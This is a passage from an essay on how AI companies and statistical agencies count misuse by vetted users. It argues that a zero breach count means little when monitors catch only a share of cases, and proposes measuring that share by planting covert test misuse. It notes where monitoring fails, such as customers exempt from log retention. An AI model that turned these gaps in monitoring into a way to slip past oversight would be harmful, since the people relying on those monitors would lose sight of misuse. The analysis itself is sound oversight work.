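Statistical agencies publish far more about whom they admit than about what goes wrong afterwards. Green and colleagues consider genuine breaches extremely rare, but they base this largely on experience, not on formal figures. OpenAI and Anthropic's help pages for their cyber programmes give no totals for suspensions or confirmed misuse. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the company's checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", but that statement doesn't help anyone estimate how much to expect.

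Even a published total of zero would prove less than it seems to. Suppose a scheme with 6,200 members, about the size of the British one, goes a year without finding a deliberate breach. If its staff would have noticed any breach, this is strong evidence that breaches are rare. If breaches occur independently and averaged three a year, the chance of a year with none would be about 5%, so the average is probably below three.

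But suppose the staff notice only some breaches. If d is the share they catch, the typical number could be as high as

3 ÷ d

before a year with no detected breaches became equally surprising. If they catch half, that is six. If they catch one in ten, it is 30, or about one member in every 200. The published figure would be zero in each case.

The share of breaches that an agency catches depends on the kind of breach. Output checkers will probably notice a table with a single person in one cell, but nobody will notice a researcher telling her husband what a neighbour earns. An AI company with full logs should catch a larger share, because its users have to type what they want. It can catch a much smaller share if a customer is exempt from data retention and there are no logs to search. Logs are also useful only if someone searches them well. Anthropic's first review of its own test records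 missed an incident that a later review caught.

If OpenAI reported two cases of misuse in one quarter and twelve in the next, misuse might have increased, or the company might have become better at detecting it. A company that expects bad publicity from the higher figure has a reason not to search thoroughly, which is another argument for having an outsider count the cases.

A low breach count also means different things for the two kinds of access. Thirty undetected breaches among economists might reveal thirty people's incomes to strangers, which would be a serious betrayal but probably wouldn't close a hospital. One thief with an exploit-capable model might close one, so an AI company needs to know about rare cases that a statistical agency could perhaps tolerate missing.

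The company could estimate d, the share of misuse its monitors catch, by planting cases. Staff or hired testers would misuse the model in agreed ways, against practice targets, without telling the monitors. If the monitors caught 15 of 20 planted cases, d would be about 0.75, and catching six real cases in the same period would suggest a true total of about eight. Real criminals probably hide better than testers do, so even eight would be a low estimate.
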